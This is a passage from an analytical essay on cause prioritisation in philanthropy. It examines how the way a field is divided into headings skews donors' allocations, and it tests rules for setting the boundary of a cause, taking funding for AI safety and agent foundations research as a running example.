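In another of the 2005 experiments, people divided a gift between local charities and an international one. Xing and colleagues report that the international share averaged 21% when all the charities appeared in one list, and 55% when people first divided the money between local and international and then divided the local share. Leonardo Cohen, who reviewed a plan to repeat the experiment, thought most people would misunderstand the second step, where the percentages again had to add up to 100 but applied only to part of the gift (Chambers 2022, *Testing the replicability of diversification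 bias and partition dependence*). That might distort the split among the local charities, but people had already set the international share in the first step.

Visual grouping alone may not be enough to change what people choose. In another 2005 experiment, people chose sweets from bowls, and how the varieties were divided among the bowls affected their choices. Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2018), in *Partition dependence in consumer choice*, ran three experiments of this type with 300 people and found no clear effect, though they don't dispute partition dependence in general. If visual grouping does have a weaker effect than named categories, a named budget line may influence a funder more than the layout of a page.

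Companies seem to spread money too evenly as well. In firms with several businesses, headquarters tends to subsidise weak divisions with money from strong ones. Economists had attributed this to conflicts of interest between headquarters and the divisions. Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011), in *Corporate Capital Allocation*, argue that it reflects a more general tendency to allocate evenly. If they are right, the way a firm is divided affects its budgets even if nobody lobbies. For example, if a firm that divides its capital equally among three divisions split one of them in two, the businesses in that former division would get half the capital instead of a third.

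The same thing could happen to a research field. Arb Research's review has six separate entries for agent foundations and closely related agendas. Suppose a donor divides money equally among headings, and ten other agendas have one heading each. This work gets 9% of the money if it appears under one heading and 37.5% if it appears under six, even though the researchers and projects are the same.

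Dividing money equally can come close to the best allocation. In the earlier example of a $1 million field with two parts, an equal split would lose only about 2 healthy years compared with the best allocation, whereas the actual split of $900,000 to $100,000 loses 31. But in the field with one large part and nine small ones, equal shares would lose about 180 healthy years. The tendency toward equal shares does most harm when parts of very different value are listed at the same level. It also makes existing budgets weaker evidence of what each part can achieve, because some of the differences between budgets may come from how a funder once listed its programmes.

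### Tests with donors

*Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, by Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein, reports the closest test to a donor's choice of cause. They asked 299 online workers to choose one of three animal charities and three environmental charities to receive a $10 donation. One menu gave each animal charity its own line and put the environmental ones together on a single line, and the other did the reverse. Both menus named all six. People chose an animal charity 85% of the time when each had its own line and 53% when they shared one. The same people also chose books, films and magazines, with gaps of 24 to 47 percentage points. The researchers drew some participants at random to receive one of their choices, so the decisions weren't purely hypothetical.

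People can't spread a single choice evenly, so this result needs another explanation. Tannenbaum and colleagues considered whether people pay more attention to options that have their own line. If so, giving unpleasant options separate lines should make them less popular, but a further experiment didn't support this. Three other experiments supported the idea that people treat a menu as information about what others usually choose. That may be sensible if whoever wrote the menu knows the subject. A donor who sees agent foundations under a separate heading on a funder's website may reasonably infer that informed people take it seriously, but the heading might also date from a programme that one former employee started.

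In *Warm Glow, Information, and Inefficient Charitable Giving*, which does not vary the categories, Null had more than 200 real donors divide a gift between a charity they already supported and several international development charities. Most gave to more than one development charity, even though the charities had similar missions and some attracted more matching money per dollar than others. Donors who spread their gifts this way gave up matching funds, and dividing money evenly would cause the same sort of loss.

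Henkel, Oslislo and Schwerter (2026), in *Cues, Attention, and Charitable Giving*, studied how wording brings particular beneficiaries to mind. In their online experiments, reminders of needs around the world increased gifts to an international cause, and reminders of local needs reduced them. In a field experiment with 105,000 donors, mentioning fellow donors in an appeal, which was meant to raise donations, lowered them by 33%, plausibly because it made people think of needs close to home. The name of a cause might have a similar effect, but this experiment didn't test names.

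None of these three studies asked donors how neglected a cause was or tested professional grantmakers. A direct test would give grantmakers the same projects and spending data under two sets of headings, then compare their budgets. Experience would probably reduce the effect of the headings, since Fox, Ratner and Lieb found a weaker effect among people with more relevant experience and among those with stronger preferences. But few people have much experience in a neglected field, so grantmakers may know very little about the causes where a good estimate is most important.

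### Paying for a part and for the whole

Economists sometimes value public goods, such as clean lakes, by asking people how much they would pay. In 1992 Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch reported that people would pay about as much for part of a public good as for the whole. If people judge importance the same way, they may rate a narrow cause as highly as the wider one that contains it, so the rating would not match the boundaries of the narrow cause.

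Critics replied that the questions were badly specified. A person who hears about a plan to clean the lakes in one district may assume that the government would go on to clean lakes everywhere, and so give a price for cleaning all of them. The two prices would then be equal even if the person valued one district's lakes less than all the lakes together.

The criticism matters less for an analyst who needs a figure for one part of a problem, because an answer about the whole problem is wrong for that purpose, whatever caused it. Someone asked "how important is agent foundations?" can easily answer with the importance of preventing an AI catastrophe. A better question would describe what the research agenda could achieve and which dangers would remain.

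### Guessed importance and counted spending

Partition dependence affects guesses but not counts made by a fixed rule. An analyst who gets spending from grant databases and staff lists will find eight people in agent foundations no matter how many other headings there are. Importance is usually a guess, so partition dependence may distort it without causing an offsetting error in the spending figure.

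Suppose a field accounts for 2% of a problem's importance and 1% of its spending, and is as tractable as the rest. A dollar spent there is then worth twice as much as the average dollar spent on the problem. Suppose also that people's guesses fall halfway between the true share and the share each item would get if the list were divided equally. The halfway point is only an illustration, since the pull towards equal shares varies between experiments.

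| | True share | Guess with two headings | Guess with ten headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 2% | 26% | 6% |
| Spending | 1% | 25.5% | 5.5% |
| Advantage if spending is also a guess | 2 times | 1.02 times | 1.09 times |
| Advantage if the analyst counts spending | 2 times | 26 times | 6 times |

If the analyst guesses both importance and spending, the errors nearly cancel and the field looks average, so the analyst misses a real opportunity. If the analyst counts spending correctly but guesses importance, the field looks three or thirteen times as good as it is, depending on the list, which adds about 1 or 2.2 points on 80,000 Hours' scale. Even if guesses move only a tenth of the way towards equal shares, a list with two headings makes the field look 3.4 times as good as it is.

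Someone who asks about a single neglected field and lumps everything else together is naturally using the two-heading list. An analyst can test how much the list matters by estimating the field's importance twice, once as one of two headings and once as one of ten. Knowing that another list exists is unlikely to remove the effect, because the people at Wesleyan who saw both sets of income categories still divided the aid much as the others had.

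## Whether any boundary is better than the rest

A donor with $100,000 could pay for one more researcher at Dovetail Research for a year. To make an estimate that divides by current resources, the donor has to choose a total for the grant's field, which could range from the 5 people at Dovetail to the 1,104 in AI safety.

The donor might use any of at least four rules to choose a total: follow natural divisions in the subject, define the problem by the work already counted, include only the projects the money could go to, or group work that uses up the same opportunities. Only the last rule identifies whose spending lowers the value of the grant, but applying it requires evidence that hardly anyone has collected.

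### Natural divisions

Philosophers call a grouping a natural kind if it reflects how the world is organised and not just what people find convenient. Gold is a standard example. Every gold atom has 79 protons, and a chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample knows it for all the others. If problems were natural kinds, an analyst could discover their boundaries instead of choosing them.

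Malaria has a fairly clear biological boundary, because only one group of parasites causes it. But useful spending on malaria doesn't always stay within that boundary. A malaria vaccine helps only against malaria, while bed nets in parts of Africa also help against lymphatic filariasis, a disfiguring worm infection carried by the same mosquitoes.

Agent foundations is harder to place, because people define it partly by its subject (goal-directed systems) and partly by its method (almost entirely mathematics). The field has eight people if defined by method, or 15 to 51 with the related agendas that Arb lists. Defining it by subject would add many thousands of economists who study rational choice and biologists who model how animals pursue food. A donor with $100,000 can't tell from the subject matter which total to divide by.

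A natural division can still be a useful clue about which work to count together. A theorem about all goal-directed systems applies to each of them, so two groups that study the same mathematical object may well be answering each other's questions. But the reason to count them together is that each group's work then leaves less for the other to do.

### The work already counted

An analyst can avoid mismatched boundaries by defining the problem as whatever the counted people could solve. For the grant, this means counting eight people and asking what their methods could achieve. Under the earlier assumptions, doubling their number would lower extinction risk by 0.05 percentage points, or about 0.006 points per new person.

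The analyst must be consistent, but they can be consistent with any group, including only Dovetail's five people. To get the same 0.006 per person with that group, they would have to judge that doubling Dovetail lowers the risk by 0.03 points, not 0.05. It is hard to see how anyone could tell which of those two figures is right.

The rule also fails for work that nobody does yet. One critic of the framework supposes that helping any poor person is equally cost-effective and that one of them, P, receives no aid. "Helping P" then has no resources, so it looks infinitely neglected, although helping P is no better than helping anyone else. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on 80,000 Hours' version of the framework, raises a similar problem with solvability, since the first dollar spent where there was no funding is an infinite percentage increase.

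John Halstead, a critic of the framework who worked at the charity adviser Founders Pledge, thought the case of P went too far. He replied that price elasticities also go to infinity at the extremes, and economists still find them useful. That seems right for malaria and diabetes, which both have large budgets. It is less reassuring for a new mathematical agenda with one researcher, which is close to the extreme. 80,000 Hours' minimum of $1 million per problem removes the infinity, but any total set by that minimum is assumed rather than counted.

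### The options open to the donor

A donor giving to Dovetail could evaluate Dovetail alone, while a donor to a general AI safety fund could evaluate the mix of projects the fund is likely to support. The two donors would use different boundaries for the same field, and both could be right. Setting the boundary by what the donation would fund also stops the cause-stuffing pump, because it leaves out the people in the war zone.

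*The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* distinguishes between expanding an existing programme and inventing something new. The value of expanding a programme such as GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, depends on how poor each recipient is, not on how many poor people there are in the world, because each extra dollar reaches one household. The size of the whole problem does matter for an invention, because the invention could contribute to solving all of it.

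By that distinction, agent foundations is closer to an invention. The $100,000 would go to one researcher, but every AI developer could use a good result. The donor should judge importance by how widely the result could be used, even though there are few ways to spend the money.

Drawing the boundary around the donor's options is less helpful for totalling the spending on a problem, because it leaves out work that the donor can't fund but that still affects what a grant achieves. Suppose researchers at an AI company would prove the same theorem a year after a grant recipient does. The grant then buys a year's head start, whether or not the donor could have given money to the company.

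### Work that uses up the same opportunities

The remaining rule puts two lines of work in one problem if they draw on a shared pool of opportunities, so that spending on either uses up the other's projects and lowers its returns. If the pool is shared, an estimate for the whole pool is right for every recipient.

Competition regulators face a similar problem when they assess how much of a market two merging companies would control. A company might sell 90% of a country's sparkling water but only 2% of its drinks. The US Justice Department adopted the *hypothetical monopolist test* in 1982 to decide which figure to use.

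The regulator starts with the narrowest product and asks whether a single firm selling all of it would profit from a small but lasting price rise, usually 5%. If the rise would lose money because too many buyers would switch to something else, the regulator adds the closest substitute and repeats the test. The market is the smallest group of products for which the price rise would be profitable.

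Suppose a bottle of sparkling water costs 60 cents to make and sells for $1, and the imaginary firm sells 1,000 bottles a day, for a profit of $400. At $1.05 it earns 45 cents a bottle, so it needs to sell 889 bottles a day to make the same profit. If the price increase would send more than 11% of sales to still water, the two belong to the same market.

The test has a well-known failure, the *cellophane fallacy*, named after a 1956 US Supreme Court case. The chemical company du Pont made about three-quarters of the cellophane sold in the United States, but cellophane was less than a fifth of flexible packaging. Because buyers readily switched between wrappings, the Court treated all flexible packaging as the market and found no monopoly. Critics pointed out that a monopolist keeps raising its price until buyers are on the verge of leaving, so the buyers' readiness to switch may have been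 a result of the monopoly.

The starting price can change whether a product counts as a market of its own. In a hypothetical example, a wrapping costs $2 a roll to make, and buyers take 1,000 rolls at $2 and 100 fewer for each extra dollar. A 5% rise from the competitive price of $2 raises profit from zero to $99, so the wrapping is its own market. But a monopolist would already charge $7, for a profit of $2,500. A 5% rise from there cuts profit to $2,488, so the regulator would wrongly include other wrappings in the market.

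### The same test for research funding

For research, the matching test would be to add resources to one line of work and measure how far the value of the next dollar falls, in that line and in others. In the earlier example, extra money for line A sharply lowered the value of a dollar for line B only when the two shared a pool, so A's budget belonged in B's total only in that case.

Partial overlap is more likely than a fully shared pool or none at all. McAleese counts 596 technical AI safety researchers outside agent foundations. Suppose each uses up a fraction w of what an agent foundations researcher would, and returns to the combined effort are logarithmic. The table gives the effective number of people to divide by, and how much the value of one more agent foundations researcher falls if either group doubles.

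| w | Effective number of people | Fall if agent foundations doubles to 16 | Fall if the other 596 double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 14 | 36% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 68 | 11% | 47% |
| 1 | 604 | 1% | 50% |

Doubling the large group would hardly help distinguish a w of 0.1 from a w of 1, even though the effective totals differ by a factor of nine. Doubling agent foundations would be more informative and would cost at most about $4 million a year. If the sixteenth researcher were nearly as valuable as the ninth, dividing by eight would be wrong. That result would mean either that the field shares its opportunities with many other people or that its problems are so hard that returns have barely begun to fall.

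Hiring eight people is easier than measuring the value of their work, which may not be clear for decades and could come mostly from one theorem. Changes in funding also tend to coincide with other changes. Giving to AI safety is on course to triple in 2026, but Coefficient Giving has also come to expect transformative AI sooner, so a change in the value of its grants could have at least two causes. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2020) noted in *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* that researchers had done little rigorous work on how cost-effectiveness is distributed. They were discussing interventions in general, many of which are much easier to measure than mathematics.

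Grantmakers could run an easier version of this test with records they already have. The Corrigibility Research Fund chose eight of more than a hundred applicants in its first round. If reviewers had scored them all, comparing the eight winners' scores with those of the next eight would suggest how quickly quality falls when a budget doubles. The scores might predict the research's achievements poorly, but the test needs only the rate at which scores fall, not the absolute value of a grant.

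The cellophane fallacy has a counterpart here. Suppose agent foundations began with a few excellent projects that nobody else would have thought of, and donors have now funded them all. The next applicant proposes something that any alignment team might do. An analyst who ran the test now would find a large shared pool and might conclude that the field never had opportunities of its own. That mistake would be serious for someone judging whether earlier donors chose well, but it matters less to a donor giving the next $100,000, who wants to know about the opportunities that remain.

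### A Nobel Prize from a crowded field

A dispute over Coefficient Giving's science grants depends on which total is used to judge neglectedness. When it was still called Open Philanthropy, the funder had a programme for scientific research, on which the world spends over $2 trillion. The programme supported work on computational protein design that later won a Nobel Prize. A critic of neglectedness cited this on the EA Forum as evidence that funding crowded fields can be worthwhile. The critic also cited US politics, where new polling and message-testing groups had outcompeted established ones, and complained that people too often treat "but that's not neglected" as a reason to stop looking.

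Others replied that "scientific research" is far too broad a unit, and the numbers support them. If 80,000 Hours' scale is extended downwards, $2 trillion scores −2.6. If protein design received, say, $200 million, it would score 5.4 by itself, and that eight-point gap represents a 10,000-fold difference in spending. The critic accepted the reply but said that it applied equally to other fields that people dismiss as crowded, including US politics. This seems fair, because if $2 trillion is the wrong total for judging a protein grant, it can't be a reason to reject one.

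Counting only the spending that uses up the same opportunities gives a better total, though not an exact one. Telescopes and particle accelerators use up no opportunities in protein design, so their budgets don't count. Drug companies' research on new proteins probably does count. Google DeepMind's spending may instead have made a grant for protein design more valuable, because its scientists developed a way to predict the structures of proteins, and designers can use such predictions to check their designs.

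The prize is weak evidence about crowded fields, because the critic picked out the grant after it had succeeded. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023) illustrates this with 1,000 people who each buy a lottery ticket. One ticket turns out to be worth a fortune and the rest nothing, but all were equally good when people bought them. To learn whether the science funding was worthwhile, someone would have to add up the results of all the programme's grants, including the failures, and compare them with the funder's other programmes.

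### Estimating the grant directly

Halstead would prefer to avoid choosing a boundary where possible. He argues that donors ultimately care about marginal value, which is the product of the three factors, so anyone who knows all three must already know what an extra dollar achieves. A donor who can estimate this directly does not need to measure the whole problem, add up everyone's spending, or assume diminishing returns.

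One of Halstead's examples is a proposed system to detect and deflect asteroids. Jason Matheny estimated that it would cost $20 billion and do as much good as saving lives at $2.50 each. Halstead compares that figure with the cost of saving a life through global health programmes, without asking how much the world spends on asteroids. A donor would still have to know whether a space agency was about to build the same system, but that question is about one project rather than a field.

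Another example also depends on a boundary. The development economist Lant Pritchett compared economic research with a well-tested anti-poverty programme that yields about $1,720 in benefits for every $1,000 spent. He assumed that the world has 40,000 economists, each costing $150,000 a year, for a total of $300 billion over fifty years. China's change of economic strategy produced about $14 trillion in extra output. Halstead notes that if all those economists raised the chance of that change by only four percentage points, they did more good per dollar than the programme. The arithmetic is right, since 4% of $14 trillion is $560 billion, or about $1,870 for every $1,000 spent.

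But "all economists" is a boundary too. The World Bank's department of development economics spends about $50 million a year, which would be $2.5 billion over fifty years. Crediting the same four percentage points to that department alone would give $224,000 for every $1,000 spent. The estimate is also an average over fifty years of research, so it doesn't show what one more economist would achieve today. Pritchett's comparison may well be sound, but it still depends on what is counted, even though it doesn't use the word "neglectedness".

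Michael Dickens points out that donors fund interventions, not causes. One year Dickens chose to donate to Raising for Effective Giving, which raises money for other charities, after looking at how much good it had done so far, how strong the evidence was, and how much new donations might achieve compared with past ones. The last consideration is close to neglectedness, applied to one organisation. For Dovetail, it means asking what a sixth researcher would do that the first five don't, which is much easier to answer than how many people work on AI safety.

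### The wider attack on neglectedness

*Against neglectedness* goes further than Halstead or Dickens and argues that considering neglectedness has made people dismiss promising causes. Its main example is climate change, which 80,000 Hours marked down partly because the US government was spending about $8 billion a year on it. The essay points out that an entrepreneur would hardly avoid an industry because it had received a large injection of cash.

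One of its arguments is that the percentage increase in resources cancels out of the formula, so its real value can't matter. That conclusion doesn't follow. Hours cancel when a driver multiplies miles per hour by hours to get a distance, yet the driver needs to know both numbers. Cancelling would make the middle terms useless only if people could estimate the final answer just as well without them.

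A stronger argument concerns problems that yield almost nothing until the work is finished, such as developing a vaccine or eradicating a disease. If the work requires a fixed amount of effort, every hour contributes equally, so returns don't diminish. Past spending can even make such a problem more attractive to fund. Suppose a breakthrough is certain to cost $10 million. A donor who arrives after others have spent $9 million gets the whole result for $1 million, while a donor who arrives after the first $1 million has to pay $9 million. Cotton-Barratt can still argue for logarithmic returns in such cases only by assuming that nobody knows how much effort is needed. That assumption is reasonable for agent foundations, but not for a vaccine in its last trial.

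The essay also doubts that existing money goes to the best projects. Of 76 British animal charities on a Wikipedia list, it counts four that seem to focus on factory farming. Some groups even work against each other, as when one climate group promotes nuclear power and another opposes it. Adding their budgets together makes the problem look crowded, even if the two campaigns cancel out. Grouping work by shared opportunities handles the animal charities well, since those that don't work on farms don't take up any of the farm projects, but the opposing campaigns would need a negative weight.

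The essay suggests judging each cause together with the person who would work on it, because a few unusual individuals do a disproportionate share of the useful work and may suit one cause far better than another. An 80,000 Hours staff member pointed out in a reply that the organization's framework already includes personal fit, which can make one cause up to 100 times better than another for a given person. That is as large as the effect of most boundary disputes, such as whether to divide by eight people or 604, which changes an estimate by a factor of 75. For the grant to Dovetail, who the new researcher is may therefore matter as much as their field.

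The same reply proposed measuring a field's effective resources as √(funding × talent), to allow for new money making an extra person more valuable. With logarithmic returns, however, new money doesn't have this effect. The logarithm of √(funding × talent) is half the logarithm of funding plus half the logarithm of talent, so the value of one more person depends only on the number of people already in the field. New money would raise that value only if returns fell more slowly than logarithmically. With logarithmic returns, people should therefore compare fields by headcount when deciding where to work and by funding when deciding where to give.

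80,000 Hours later said that complications of this kind probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change without reversing their order.

### When a direct estimate is out of reach

A commenter on Halstead's argument agreed with much of it but gave technical AI safety as an exception. They would struggle to say how much good $1,000 does there, or even to check whether someone else's answer was sensible. They felt at least somewhat more confident estimating how good it would be to solve the problem, how much of it doubling the effort would solve, and how much people spend on it now. Another commenter doubted that these estimates were any easier, because both methods require some idea of what it would take to make AI safe.

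Both views have a point. By the earlier estimates, one more researcher lowers the risk by about 0.0009 percentage points in AI safety as a whole and 0.006 percentage points in agent foundations. Nobody has the experience to tell such small numbers apart, so asking people to estimate them directly is unlikely to work. But the importance and tractability figures used to calculate them were also guesses. The three-factor method adds a headcount, which people can check, but the headcount is also the input that depends most on the boundary.

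*The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* recommends the three factors as a substitute where cost-effectiveness calculations are impractical. It says they lead to faster progress when information is scarce, make people look at a cause from several angles, and are more robust to a major error in one part of the research. The last claim is true of a rough overall judgment, in which two good scores can outweigh a bad one, but not when an analyst multiplies the factors, because a tenfold error in any of them then causes a tenfold error in the result.

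One reader objected that people take their best estimate of a cause's effectiveness, split it into three scores, and recombine them, losing information at each step. The objection is right when all three scores come from a single overall impression, but it doesn't apply if the spending figure comes from a separate source, such as a staff list.

A donor can also combine the two kinds of estimate by multiplying the average value of a dollar in the field by how many times better than average the grant is. The donor estimates the average from the three factors, and the multiple from knowledge of the people and their plans. On the earlier figures, the Dovetail grant is worth 0.0009 points times about seven if the field is AI safety, or 0.006 points times one if it is agent foundations. A wider boundary lowers the average and raises the multiple, and the product stays the same as long as the donor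 re-estimates the multiple whenever the boundary changes.

### Whether causes differ more than the work inside them

Dividing work into causes is useful only if it separates good options from bad ones. If projects vary enormously within each cause and the causes hardly differ on average, a donor learns very little from knowing which cause a project belongs to.

80,000 Hours gathered data on cost-effectiveness from several lists of programmes. One list covers health programmes in poor countries, another covers public health in the UK, and a third covers about 370 American social policies, including separate groups for schooling and criminal justice. In most of the larger lists, the top 2.5% of programmes were 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the mean, and the values were roughly lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve.

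These figures can be used to test a boundary. If both groups are lognormal, the gap between their medians and the spread within each determine the chance that a random programme from the better group beats a random one from the other. That chance would be 50% if the boundary were useless.

| Boundary | Gap between medians | Typical spread within each group | Chance that the better group wins |
|---|---|---|---|
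| Health in poor countries or in the UK | 38 times | Factors of 9 and 13 | 86% |
| US schooling or criminal justice | 1.6 times | Factors of 5 and 3 | 60% |

The boundary between poor and rich countries is very informative. Even the top 2.5% of British programmes do less good for the money than the average programme in poor countries. The boundary between schooling and criminal justice is far less so, although most people would see them as more different subjects than health in one country and health in another. (The comparison leaves out American programmes that did harm.)

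Errors in the data add to the spread within each group, which makes both boundaries look less informative than they are. The list for poor countries included an estimate that $1,000 spent on malaria nets would save 90 years of healthy life. GiveWell's 2022 estimate was equivalent to about 6 years, one fifteenth as much. Donors had funded some of the best opportunities in the meantime, but 80,000 Hours attributes most of the fall to errors in the original figure.

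After allowing for such errors, 80,000 Hours guesses that the best measurable programmes in a cause are 3 to 10 times as good as the mean. It also guesses that the spread would be wider if it included work nobody can measure in advance. It thinks causes often differ by a factor of 100 or 1,000, and concludes that choosing a cause matters more than choosing an intervention. The essayist Brian Tomasik expects smaller differences. He suspects that many charities differ by at most 10 to 100 times, and by less than about 5 times within a field.

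Both therefore expect more variation between causes than within them. The evidence for differences within causes comes from data, though noisy, while the evidence for the larger differences between causes is mostly argument, since no list measures farm animals, asteroids and malaria in the same units. Greaves and colleagues treat the comparison as an open question.

Whether causes matter more than interventions also depends on how broadly each cause is defined. All the variation in how good projects are falls within causes if everything counts as one cause, and between causes if each project counts as its own. Splitting global health into rich and poor countries moves a great deal of variation from "within" to "between" without changing any programme. The claim that causes matter more is therefore always relative to a particular list of causes. A donor can compare two lists of about the same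 length to see which separates good projects from bad ones more sharply.

Nobody has the data for agent foundations. If it were seven times as good as AI safety in general, and projects in each varied by a typical factor of five, a random grant in agent foundations would be better than a random grant in AI safety about 80% of the time. If it were only twice as good, the chance would be 62%, and the donor with $100,000 would learn more from reading the applicants' proposals than from deciding which field each one belongs to.
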